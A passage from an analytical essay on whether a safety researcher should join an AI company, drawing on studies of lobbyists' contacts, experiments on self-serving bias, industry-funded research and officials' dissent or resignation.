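The best measurements of what contacts are worth come from lobbying, because US law requires lobbyists to disclose their clients and fees. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied people who worked for members of Congress before becoming lobbyists. When a senator leaves office, a lobbyist who used to work for that senator loses a useful contact but keeps her skills and her knowledge of how Congress works. If her revenue falls more than that of similar lobbyists whose senators stayed, the difference measures what the contact was worth.

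Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that when a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue on average. For the median lobbyist, that was about $182,000 a year in fees from the contracts she worked on, though not all of that would have been her own pay. Revenue dropped within six months of the senator's departure and was still about 20% lower three years later. There was no sign that it had been falling beforehand. The loss was larger when the senator had sat on a powerful committee, at 36% for Finance and 31% for Appropriations. Lobbyists whose senators had sat on neither had no statistically detectable loss.

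Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared the value of lobbyists' contacts with that of their expertise. They couldn't observe meetings, so they treated a lobbyist's campaign donations to a politician as a sign of contact. When politicians moved to new committees, the lobbyists connected to them tended to switch to the issues those committees handled. For instance, a health care lobbyist became more likely to work on defence if her contact moved to a defence committee. Clients paid 8 to 10% more for a team with a relevant contact, but only 3 to 5% more for a team with a relevant specialist. When the researchers estimated how much each lobbyist added to fees, well-connected lobbyists still earned a premium, but specialists did not.

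Expertise did seem to help lobbyists get a hearing from the opposing party. Among the lobbyists connected to a typical politician, about 26% of the specialists belonged to the opposing party, compared with about 17% of the non-specialists. Bertrand and colleagues take this as a sign that politicians want information from experts, including experts with the opposite bias.

These studies make it more plausible that a manager would listen to an insider more often than to an equally knowledgeable outsider. They don't support any particular figure, such as the invented 30% and 10% in the tester's calculation. Fees measure what clients are willing to pay, so a 24% fall in fees doesn't necessarily mean a 24% fall in influence. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence that clients got anything for their money. Lobbyists also argue for whatever their clients want, so their fees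 don't show how often a manager would accept advice to delay a product.

The lobbying results also suggest that influence gained through a contact depends on that person staying in power. This may have happened at OpenAI too. Kahn's sources said Sutskever was the only member of the safety team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its computing power. In November 2023, as a board member, he voted to fire Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power then got worse. Another said the team had been short from the beginning, so Sutskever's presence may have helped less than the others thought.

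### Cases where a researcher tried to change a decision

A convincing account of inside influence would include what the organisation planned to do, what the researcher said, and what the organisation did afterwards. Few public accounts include all three.

Irving gives one of the more specific accounts. In his first few days at AISI, officials asked for his input on the wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises that AI companies made in 2024, to make sure the technical details were right. An outside critic would probably not have seen the draft in time. But Irving doesn't say which words he changed, or whether any company behaved differently as a result. He also writes that he has seen many examples of technical research informing important policy choices, and that much of this happens behind the scenes. As AISI's chief scientist, he was in a position to know and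 may well be right, but readers have to take his word for it.

Zvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes a more detailed account, by the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, of OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic but was then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. His top demand was to keep a clause in OpenAI's charter under which it would stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building human-level AI, and help it instead. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

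If the account is accurate, Amodei won the argument but the concession was later largely undone, and he found out only because he read the contract. Someone with less access might have gone on believing that the demand had succeeded. Amodei now leads a competitor and has an interest in how people remember the episode, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on his version alone. Still, the episode is a reason to be careful with any insider's claim to have changed a decision, because she may know what her managers agreed to but not what they did.

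### How access varies with rank

Companies show some information only to the staff who need it, so two researchers at the same employer can have very different access. The tester might have full use of a new model but never hear the discussion about when to release it. Buck guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outsider knows and what the chief executive knows. She might still miss a lot, and she may learn little about rival companies, where the important discovery could be.

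Influence also depends on rank. The superalignment team's leaders were among the most senior researchers at OpenAI, yet executives above Leike refused the team's requests. Irving says AISI offers plenty of access to very senior officials, but he was a research director encouraging others at that level to apply. He adds that government staff who get results tend to receive more freedom. Someone who joins at a lower level may therefore gain influence slowly, and might leave before she has much.

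A researcher's stake doesn't have to grow at the same rate. A junior employee may hold shares worth a lot to her while having almost no say in what the company does. The average value of access at a company is therefore of limited use to the tester. She needs to know which models she could test, who would read her reports, and whether those readers could delay a release.

### Credibility after leaving

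People may take a former insider more seriously because she has seen how the organisation works. When Leike resigned from OpenAI, he could describe the shortage of computing power from experience, and five people familiar with the team's work backed up his account. An outsider making the same complaint would have had to rely on rumours.

Lobbying also provides a little evidence. Bertrand and colleagues estimated that White House experience raised the amount a lobbyist added to fees by 12 to 15%, after allowing for her expertise and for her contacts as measured by donations. The increase could reflect credibility, contacts that donations don't capture, or the White House's hiring of capable people.

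Working at OpenAI did not prevent Paul Christiano from later holding positions of trust. According to Transformer, he went on to found an independent research centre and then became head of safety at the US government's centre for testing AI models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. His reputation as a researcher may explain all of this, even if his time as an employee did not help. His board appointment also shows that an institution can benefit from an adviser's credibility. *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics of the company, notes that he joined during an uproar over OpenAI's safety record and says the timing was more like a PR move than proactive governance.

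A company background can also count against someone, as it may have for Collin Burns when he lost his post at the same government centre. And a former insider loses some of her advantage over time. If Buck's estimate is roughly right, most of what she knew about new models would be common knowledge within a few months of her leaving. Her contacts would be useful while they stayed in their jobs. Her knowledge of how the company makes decisions would probably stay useful for longer, unless the decision-makers changed.

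### Why the record is incomplete

Both successes and failures of inside influence go unreported, partly because of confidentiality. A researcher who has persuaded her managers to drop a dangerous plan may also keep quiet to avoid embarrassing them, since she may want to persuade them again. If the company announces the change, it can present the decision as its own.

Failures to change a decision from inside are awkward for everyone who remains. A researcher who loses an argument has to keep working with the people who won it, and the company has no reason to publicise her objection. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs or their shares. Many failures probably stay private because nothing dramatic follows, as when a manager postpones a test and nobody raises it again.

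Some failures leave no trace even inside the company, because nobody has to overrule a researcher who never proposes a study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish.

These gaps make it impossible to estimate the success rate by counting published cases. Suppose insiders try to change 100 decisions and succeed 30 times. If 10% of the successes and 30% of the failures become public, readers will hear of 3 successes and 21 failures, and may conclude that insiders succeed about one time in eight. If those percentages are reversed, readers will hear of 9 successes and 7 failures, and may conclude that insiders succeed more than half the time. Angry resignations probably make failures more visible, while recruiters and company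 announcements make successes more visible, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The tester might learn more by privately asking several current and former employees in similar jobs about one decision each of them tried to change. She could ask what the company had planned, what it did, and who else argued for the same change. They may remember having more influence than they did, and confidentiality will limit their answers. But if people who have been there for years can't name a single decision they influenced, she should probably assume that the manager will listen to her less often than she hopes.

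## How much does a stake bias what researchers conclude?

Talking to current and former staff may help the tester judge how much influence she would have, but she won't learn from them how biased she would become. For that she needs some idea of b, the number of points by which the job would lower her estimates of danger. Economists and psychologists have studied similar biases in experiments that give people a stake at random. The groups are alike on average and see the same information, so a reliable difference between their judgements must come from the stake. These experiments used litigants, auditors and debaters, so they can only suggest what might happen to an AI researcher.

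### Learning your side before or after the evidence

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) asked pairs of people to settle a motorcyclist's $100,000 lawsuit against a car driver. Both people in a pair read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real case in Texas, and both knew this. Each wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and guessed what the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the actual award, which was $30,560. They then had 30 minutes to agree, and each paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without a settlement.

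Some pairs learned their roles as plaintiff or defendant before they read the testimony. Others learned their roles just before negotiating, after they had read the testimony and made their estimates. Autor (2006) gives the reasoning behind this design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*: people may find it easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

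The results supported this. Knowing the roles first widened the gap between the two sides' predictions of the award by about $25,000, a quarter of the sum in dispute, according to *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which compares the sizes of these effects across laboratory studies. The original study had only 94 participants, though, and a replication, *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019), found an effect about half as large.

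*Bribing the Self* (Gneezy and colleagues, 2020) found something similar with financial advice. Advisers compared two investments for a client and received a commission if they recommended a particular one. Those who learned about the commission before they compared the investments were more likely to think the client would prefer the one that paid it. Schwardmann and colleagues list a difference of 34 percentage points among 900 online workers, although nobody paid them for the accuracy of that belief.

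Both groups of advisers knew about the commission when they gave their advice, so both had the same reason to lie. But an adviser who had already decided that the other investment was better would have had to lie to earn the commission. An adviser who knew about the commission from the start could give more weight to evidence for the investment that paid it, and then recommend that investment sincerely. A stake therefore seems to bias advice more when people know about it while they are interpreting the evidence.

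People who already know their side may have a partial remedy. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) repeated the lawsuit experiment but asked some participants to list the weaknesses in their own case. Autor notes that this group showed much less bias. Before she submits each report, the tester could similarly write down the best reasons to think the model is more dangerous than she has concluded.

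### Do people believe their own biased estimates?

An adviser who slants a report to please a client might still know the truth. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this by asking people for a second, private estimate and paying them for accuracy.

In one experiment, 112 people negotiated the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients on the price. Each agent then privately estimated the company's value, knowing that only the experimenter would see the estimate, and earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the figure set by a panel of eight professors. This gave agents who had knowingly exaggerated a reason to stop. Even so, the sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million, while the panel's figure was $14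 million.

The agents realised that their roles had affected them, but badly underestimated how much. On average, the buyers' agents thought their estimates were about $0.1 million too low, when they were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. The sellers' agents thought theirs were about $0.9 million too high, when they were at least $2.9 million too high. In a further experiment, 57% of agents took a bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% of all the agents' estimates were that close. So if the tester concludes that the job has biased her by two points, adding two points back will probably not be enough.

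Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of the client's result, and some could earn future business from a satisfied client. The type of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates. Agents on a fixed fee gained nothing by favouring their clients, but favoured them anyway. This fits what the Anthropic employee wrote under Carlsmith's essay, that his social surroundings biased him far more than his equity did. But the experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. The agents could also earn only tens of dollars at most, so the result is weak evidence about sums large enough to change someone's life.

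In the further experiment, all agents received the same fixed fee but differed in how well they knew their clients. The sellers' agents still gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million against $11.3 million). Agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but the sample was so small that this difference could be due to chance.

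Professional training offers at most partial protection against bias. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Auditors who imagined the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. Nobody's pay depended on the answer. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. The consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

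*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, an earlier paper by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), uses the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The experiments support the idea that people don't notice, but were too short to show whether the bias grows over the years.

### Experienced debaters

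Students and volunteers in a laboratory might be easier to sway than people who argue for a living. Schwardmann and colleagues therefore went to four international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. They surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries on 19 motions, such as whether to regret free movement within the European Union. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. Just before each debate, the researchers asked them how likely some factual statements were to be true. More accurate answers gave them a better chance at a cash prize.

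Before the debaters knew the motions, the two sides held the same beliefs about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters rated facts that helped their side as about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also became about 6 points more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win. The sides did not clearly differ in how they divided money between charities, so the debaters' beliefs seem to have changed more than their values.

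Hearing the other side's arguments for an hour barely helped. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed to about 5 points, while the gap in confidence grew to about 8. In two of the competitions, the researchers raised the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 and found no clear reduction in bias. More experienced and successful debaters had less biased factual beliefs but were just as overconfident in their side. The competitions' judges could predict that debaters would persuade themselves, so knowing about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to remove it.

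Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to preparation. Debaters thought of more arguments for their own side and didn't account for having searched harder for them. A safety researcher could do the same without noticing. If she spends a month trying to explain away an alarming result and an afternoon checking a reassuring one, she will end up with better arguments for reassurance than for alarm.

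Overall, the effects were about a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies. Researchers may have chosen laboratory topics that left a lot of room for bias, and journals may have preferred striking results. On the other hand, the debaters had held their positions for only 15 minutes and would soon argue the opposite side on another topic.

The tester can use these numbers to estimate b very roughly. The adjudicators' own beliefs fell about midway between the two sides', so a gap of 7 points means each side moved about 3.5. On her scale from 0 to 100, that is well below the 8 points at which a single insider becomes less accurate than an outsider. But the average laboratory effect in Schwardmann and colleagues' comparison is about three times as large as the one they found for factual beliefs. An effect that large would make b about 12, above the 10.4 at which her advice becomes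 worse than the manager's own estimate. Neither figure is a forecast, because probabilities about debating topics differ from danger ratings. But some plausible values of b are small enough for her advice to help and others are large enough for it to harm, so she can't assume that hers would help.

### A job puts the stake first

In the experiments, people made better judgements when they assessed the evidence before they learned which answer would suit them. An employee can rarely do this. The tester would know whose model she was testing before she saw any results, and she would get all the private information that made the job attractive after she already had a stake.

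The views Carlsmith published before he joined Anthropic will help him and his readers notice if his views change, but they can't prevent his stake from biasing how he reads later evidence.

Forming her own view before she sees her employer's may not help much either. Moore and colleagues had half the auditors work out the correct accounting themselves before judging the company's version, and the other half do so afterwards. The order made no difference. Even the auditors who worked out their own answer first already knew who had hired them.

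The tester could recover some of the benefit by hiding her stake from herself for particular tasks. A colleague could mix answers from her employer's model with answers from a rival's, remove the names, and ask her to score how dangerous each one is. Before running a test, she could also write down which results would lead her to recommend a delay. Neither method works for broad questions, such as whether the company should train a more powerful model, because she can't forget who employs her when she answers them.

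### Published findings

To study the effects of years of pay and loyalty, researchers have to compare published work by people with and without a stake. People aren't randomly assigned to these groups, so a difference between them may reflect selection effects or insiders' better information as well as changed beliefs.

The best-studied case is medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by source of funding. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to have favourable results and 34% more likely to have favourable conclusions. So if 50 of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would.

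Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks of quality, and were better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment, so poor technique doesn't explain the difference. A company can get a welcome result from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. It may also know more about which drugs are promising, and pay for large trials mainly when it has good reason to expect success. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often, because knowing that a drug is promising wouldn't lead someone to describe the results more generously than the data allowed.

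The tester is more like a central bank economist who studies the bank's own policies. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Fabo et al., 2021) compared 54 studies of quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to lower long-term interest rates and stimulate the economy. Papers by central bank researchers reported larger effects on output and inflation than papers by academics, and used more positive language in their summaries. Central bank researchers who reported larger effects on output also later had more successful careers.

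We would expect this pattern if the banks rewarded welcome findings and their staff noticed. In a survey included in the study, central banks also reported that managers were substantially involved in research. But people who believe in monetary policy may be more likely to work at central banks, and staff who handle the purchases may understand their effects better than academics do. The link with careers is also a correlation, and the researchers who found large effects might have been better at their jobs in other ways. So the study shows that insiders differ from outsiders in the direction that suits the insiders' interests, but it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to error or which group is wrong.

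### How funding can bias a field without changing anyone

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company could bias a whole field without corrupting any researcher. In its model, scientists honestly want to know which of two treatments is better, but they use different methods, some of which favour the worse treatment. A company that sells this treatment funds the scientists whose methods already favour it. These scientists don't change their methods or beliefs, but they can now run more studies.

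Other scientists read all the published studies and reasonably adjust their opinions, but those studies now lean towards the company's product. The funded scientists also publish more, which helps them get jobs and train students, who learn the same methods. After a while, the methods that make the product look good are common among newcomers who have never taken the company's money.

Holman and Bruner connect the model to drugs for irregular heartbeats. Doctors gave these drugs to heart attack survivors because irregular heartbeats after an attack are a warning sign of death. Researchers who measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats got good results, and companies supported that research. In a later large trial that measured deaths instead, patients taking some of these drugs were more likely to die. The earlier researchers could still have reported their measurements accurately,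 because the drugs did suppress the irregular beats.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could become. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the danger of AI models, and the true figure is 50. Half use a method that reads 10 points too low, and half use one that reads 10 points too high. Each publishes one study a year, so the average published estimate is 50. A company then funds everyone who uses the low-reading method, which lets each of them publish three studies a year. Every year a fifth of the researchers using each method retire, and universities replace them with newcomers, split between the two methods in proportion to the number of studies published using each.

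| | Researchers using the low-reading method | Their share of studies | Average published estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| First year of funding | 50% | 75% | 45 |
| After 5 years | 72% | 88% | 42 |
| After 10 years | 85% | 95% | 41 |

More than half of the eventual shift comes in the first year, before any newcomers arrive, because some researchers can publish more. The company hasn't asked anyone to alter a result, and each of the 100 researchers could truthfully tell an investigator that money had never changed their mind.

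Real fields have some defences that this example leaves out. Researchers argue about methods, and someone may notice that the two methods give different answers and work out why. But the people best placed to do this also need money and access, and a company that controls access to its models can choose who gets either.

Under the model, the tester has reason to worry even if she is sure that a salary wouldn't affect her. The company read her published work before it made the offer. It may want her because she is good or because her tests tend to find its models fairly safe, and it probably couldn't separate these reasons. If her methods happen to underestimate risk, the job would give them more computing power, publicity and imitators. She could look for signs that the company favors reassuring results by asking which other testers it has approached and whether it has ever hired someone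 whose results embarrassed it.

### Social media research

In social media research, as in AI safety research, outsiders depend on the companies for data and experiments. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money or collaborated with their employees within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. They found such a tie for 49% of the articles, although only 20% gave any sign of one.

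Only 21% of authors had an industry tie, but the top tenth of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more articles in the sample almost always had a tie. Holman and Bruner's model predicts this pattern, but the pattern could also arise if companies like to work with famous researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether prominence attracts industry ties or the ties help people become prominent.

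Their most relevant finding is that industry ties were more common in research on some questions than on others. They divided the articles into five topics. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, much of it experiments on users who pass on false headlines. Ties were rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by the companies' own designs. There were nearly twice as many articles on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics, though other scientists cited them only about half as often on average.

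A company would probably rather have scientists study its users' mistakes than its own. It could get more research on users by changing what researchers want to study or by supporting those who already wanted to study users, and the data don't show which happened. The comparison also covers only broad topics, so it doesn't show whether authors with ties reach more favourable conclusions than independent authors who study the same question.

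The 49% figure also counts conflicts of interest, so it shouldn't be read as the share of articles that are biased. Past work with one Microsoft employee counts as a tie, even if the article is about Twitter. But the search missed many ties. When the researchers checked the CVs of the journals' academic editors, they found that public records had revealed only 14% of the years in which companies had funded these editors. A third of the articles with an academic editor had an editor with a recent tie to industry. After estimating the reviewers' ties as well, Bak-Coleman and colleagues concluded that only about one article in five was independent of industry from writing to publication. The estimate for reviewers relies on 82 who agreed to be named, and they may not be typical.

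Bak-Coleman and colleagues have some ties to the industry themselves. Microsoft has given money and computing credits to a research centre where two of them work, and one was named on a Meta grant in 2018, though he received none of the money. They disclose these ties, which are no reason to dismiss their results. But the ties do show how hard it would be to find a comparison group with none.

### Outsiders' own stakes

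Turning the job down would not make the tester unbiased, because she would still need a salary or grants, and the people who pay for outside research have opinions too.

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who ran a programme on monopolies at the think tank New America, praised the decision in a statement on its website. New America had received more than $21 million since 1999 from Google, Eric Schmidt, who was executive chairman of Google's parent company, and his family's foundation. Kenneth Vogel (2017) reported in *Google Critic Ousted From Think Tank Funded by the Tech Giant* that Schmidt had expressed his displeasure to New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, and that she soon told Lynn his team would have to leave.

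Slaughter denied that Google's money was the reason and said Lynn had repeatedly failed to work openly with his colleagues. Google also denied any part in it. Outsiders can't determine her motive, but Lynn kept his views and continued the same work at a new organisation. If the funding did play a part, it had a selection effect, changing who spoke for New America rather than what anyone believed. Those who stayed could also have decided that some subjects were unsafe, and a survey of their published work would not show what they had chosen not to write.

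Outsiders can have the opposite stake. A charity that worries about AI may prefer to fund researchers whose methods give high estimates of the danger. In the invented example, a charity that tripled the output of everyone using the high-reading method would bring the average published estimate back to 50 in the first year. This works only because the two errors in the example are the same size, and nobody knows the size of either in real life. The experiments on agents and debaters suggest that taking a side can bias people even when no money depends on it, so someone who has spent years arguing that a company is reckless may find it hard to judge reassuring evidence fairly.

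This changes the tester's earlier comparison, which treated the outsider as unbiased. If the outsider's estimates are off by 5 points, her expected squared error rises from 100 to 125, and the limit on b below which an insider does better rises from 8 to about 9.4. But the outsider's bias doesn't improve the insider's advice, which still does harm once b passes 10.4.

The direction of the outsider's bias also matters if the manager listens to both advisers. Suppose the insider's estimates are 5 points too low on average, the outsider's are 5 points too high, and the manager averages the two. The biases cancel, and the expected squared error falls to 34, lower than either adviser's alone. If the outsider depends on the company's money and also estimates 5 points too low, the error is 59, hardly better than the insider's 61. An outside critic is therefore most useful to the manager when her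 income and reputation don't depend on the company. If the tester's outside funding would come from the same company, or from people with a large investment in it, she would lose much of her access by refusing the job and might still have a similar bias.

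## Why do insiders stay silent, and when does speaking up or leaving work?

Even if the job left the tester's beliefs unchanged, it could change what she tells the manager. An employee who disagrees with a decision can object privately or publicly, resign, or say nothing. Government officials have left some of the most detailed accounts of why people say nothing.

### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson worked on East Asia at the US State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, as limited American involvement in Vietnam grew into a major war. After leaving, he wrote *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) to explain why able officials with doubts had done so little to stop it.

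Thomson attributes part of the silence to what he calls the effectiveness trap. Officials prized their "effectiveness", a mixture of training, style and connections that made powerful people listen to them. They could lose it by objecting too often, so they gave way on the current issue to keep their influence for a later one. The same reasoning discouraged them from resigning, because an official who stayed might still prevent a few bad things. Thomson saw this in senior men with wealth and secure reputations as well as in young men.

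Each decision to wait can be sensible, yet the same reasoning can justify waiting forever. Suppose the tester can make one serious objection before her managers stop listening to her. She expects the next decision to matter 20% more than this one, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she will lose her influence before then anyway, perhaps in a reorganisation (both figures are invented). Waiting is worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 times as much as objecting now, so she waits. She makes the same calculation at the next decision and waits again. After ten rounds she still hasn't objected, and there is only a 35% chance that she has any influence left.

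Her arithmetic is correct. If she did object after waiting ten times, the expected benefit would be about 6.5 units, more than twice what she could get today. But a later date always looks better still, so if she keeps choosing the better option, she never objects and gets nothing. The answer is also very sensitive to her guesses. If the chance of losing her influence is 20% instead of 10%, waiting is worth only 0.96 times as much as objecting now, so she should object now. She can't estimate that chance precisely enough to tell 10% from 20%, and staying quiet is more comfortable.

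Holding back is still sometimes right. A tester who fights over the wording of every report may be ignored when she discovers a serious danger. Waiting makes most sense when today's decision could be reversed and she can name a later one that she has reason to think she is more likely to win. If she can't name one, she is probably in the trap.

There is also an argument for keeping objections private. *Why States Believe Foolish Ideas* (Van Evera, 2002) points out that leaders who fear leaks let only supporters of a policy work on it, and avoid commissioning studies that would look bad in a newspaper. An employee who makes every disagreement public could therefore lead her managers to consult fewer critics.

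But people can overestimate the risk of objecting. Van Evera mentions the US general George Marshall, who bluntly criticised his superiors several times. His peers assumed they would fire him, but he still won promotion. Van Evera thinks Marshall was an exception and that his peers were right about what usually happens to blunt critics.

### Dissent that changes nothing

An insider can also object regularly, keep her job and have no effect. George Ball, the US under secretary of state, argued against escalating the war in Vietnam when the rest of President Johnson's advisers were urging it. Johnson went to war in July 1965 anyway. American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007) judges that Ball's arguments turned out to be sound.

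Thomson describes how Ball's colleagues made him the official devil's advocate and asked him from time to time to make his case. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, the others felt that they had given the opposing view a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Thomson calls this the domestication of dissenters. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", and Thomson admits that he enjoyed being called his employer's "favorite dove". He also concedes that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left earlier. Nobody can check this, which is one reason an official in Ball's position can always find grounds for staying.

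The White House also used people with doubts to calm critics of the war, which they did well because they took the critics' arguments seriously. One of Thomson's colleagues, who had dealt with Indochina since 1954, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations, such as drafting replies to important critics and meeting delegations of protesters. Thomson had to prepare a pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and lost a fight to put a question mark after the title. An AI company could use a respected safety researcher in the same way, even if nobody took her advice. The tester should worry if she spends more time defending the company's decisions to outsiders than influencing those decisions.

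Officials in the effectiveness trap silence themselves, but sometimes an insider tells a newcomer to keep quiet. In 2009 Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, chaired a panel that Congress had set up to oversee the bank bailout. That spring she had dinner with Lawrence Summers, President Obama's chief economic adviser. The panel had recently concluded that taxpayers were at far greater risk of losses than the Treasury had acknowledged, according to PeaceWorker's *From Outside or Inside, the Deck Looks Stacked*. In *A Fighting Chance*, Warren (2014) recalls Summers telling her that she could be an outsider, free to speak her mind but ignored by people in power, or an insider, with access to powerful people who would listen to her ideas, provided that she never criticised other insiders.

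This is Warren's account, and a spokeswoman for Summers did not respond to a request for comment. If the rule holds at an AI company, access is less valuable when it matters most, because a report of serious danger usually implies that another insider made a mistake. But Summers's two options don't cover everyone. Warren said in an interview, *Web Extra*, that his rule is why she will never be an insider, yet by then she was a US senator, who had power over the officials she criticised and did not depend on them for her job.

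### Exit, voice and loyalty

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives a more general account of exit (leaving), voice (objecting from within) and loyalty, an attachment that makes people try voice before they leave. As *Flight as Fight* summarises it, exit is any deliberate departure from a group that changes its membership, and people can use it to resist.

A threat to leave can strengthen an objection if managers believe it and would miss the person. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in 2023, staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within days. But the staff wanted to restore a chief executive in whom board members had lost confidence, so the episode doesn't show that a threat over safety would work. A single researcher who threatens to leave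 has much less power unless she is very hard to replace.

Loyalty keeps critics inside an institution long enough for their objections to work, but managers can safely ignore a critic they are sure will never leave. Hirschman also noticed that loyalty can become strongest when an institution threatens to do the most harm, because its critics feel that they must stay to prevent the worst of it.

Leaving can also harm those who remain. In one of Hirschman's examples, a public school is declining, and the parents who care most about quality may be the first to move their children to private schools. The school then loses the people most likely to demand improvements. The same could happen to a safety team. Suppose ten researchers rate the danger of a model at 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, so that their average is 50. If the three most worried resign, the average falls to 35, and the manager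 hears a more reassuring view although nobody has changed their mind.

A Foreign Affairs essay on Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during much of the Vietnam War, argues that more senior officials should be prepared to resign for their convictions, because citizens could then be sure that those who stayed believed in the policy. That would help the public judge officials' statements, but it would also leave fewer people inside the government who could tell it that it was wrong.

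### What happens to officials who resign

In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck surveyed American and British officials who resigned in the twentieth century. They counted a resignation as a protest if the official criticised the government loudly, clearly and under their own name between six months before leaving and two years after. Shapiro (1976) gives their main figures in *Book Review*.

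| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Resigners who protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet resigners who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck concluded that American officials keep quiet because protest ruins their careers. British ministers who resign keep their seats in Parliament, so they have a platform and a way back into office. Thomson had also noticed that American officials lack this refuge.

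Shapiro doubts that the figures show how much protesting harms an official's career. A protester may have failed to return to government because a different party took office, or because he no longer wanted a post. British officials who left quietly also regained their status about twice as often as Americans who did the same, so the difference between the two countries can't be due only to how they treat protesters. The figures also don't show how often a resignation changed a policy.

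Shapiro also questions whether protesters are more honest or principled than other people. Someone who has resigned publicly wants to justify the decision and may choose facts that support it. A resigning AI researcher knows more than an outsider, but her account still needs checking.

One of the most effective American resignations came during the Watergate scandal. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating him. Richardson refused and resigned, as did his deputy, William Ruckelshaus. Shapiro credits them with helping to force Nixon to hand over the White House tapes, and with helping to bring about a new prosecutor and the House committee's impeachment investigation. They were objecting to a specific order that everyone could understand, and Congress had the power to act. Richardson had also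 promised the Senate that he wouldn't fire Cox without cause, so he had in effect set a condition for leaving in advance.

The next official in line, Robert Bork, stayed and fired Cox. He told Congress that the White House's decision was final, and that if he had resigned too, others would probably have followed and crippled the Justice Department. Richardson and Ruckelshaus had both encouraged him to stay. He kept the prosecution team running and appointed Cox's successor, which Shapiro considers an important part of the investigation's success. So the two resignations may have worked partly because Bork stayed. His case for staying was also stronger than the usual hope of influencing some unspecified later decision, because he could name the specific harm his resignation would cause.

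The tester is in one way more like a British minister than an American official. AI researchers are in demand, so a rival company, a university or a nonprofit might hire her at a similar level. This makes protesting less risky for her, though she could lose unvested shares. It also makes critics more likely to leave the company.

### Scientific advisers who spoke publicly

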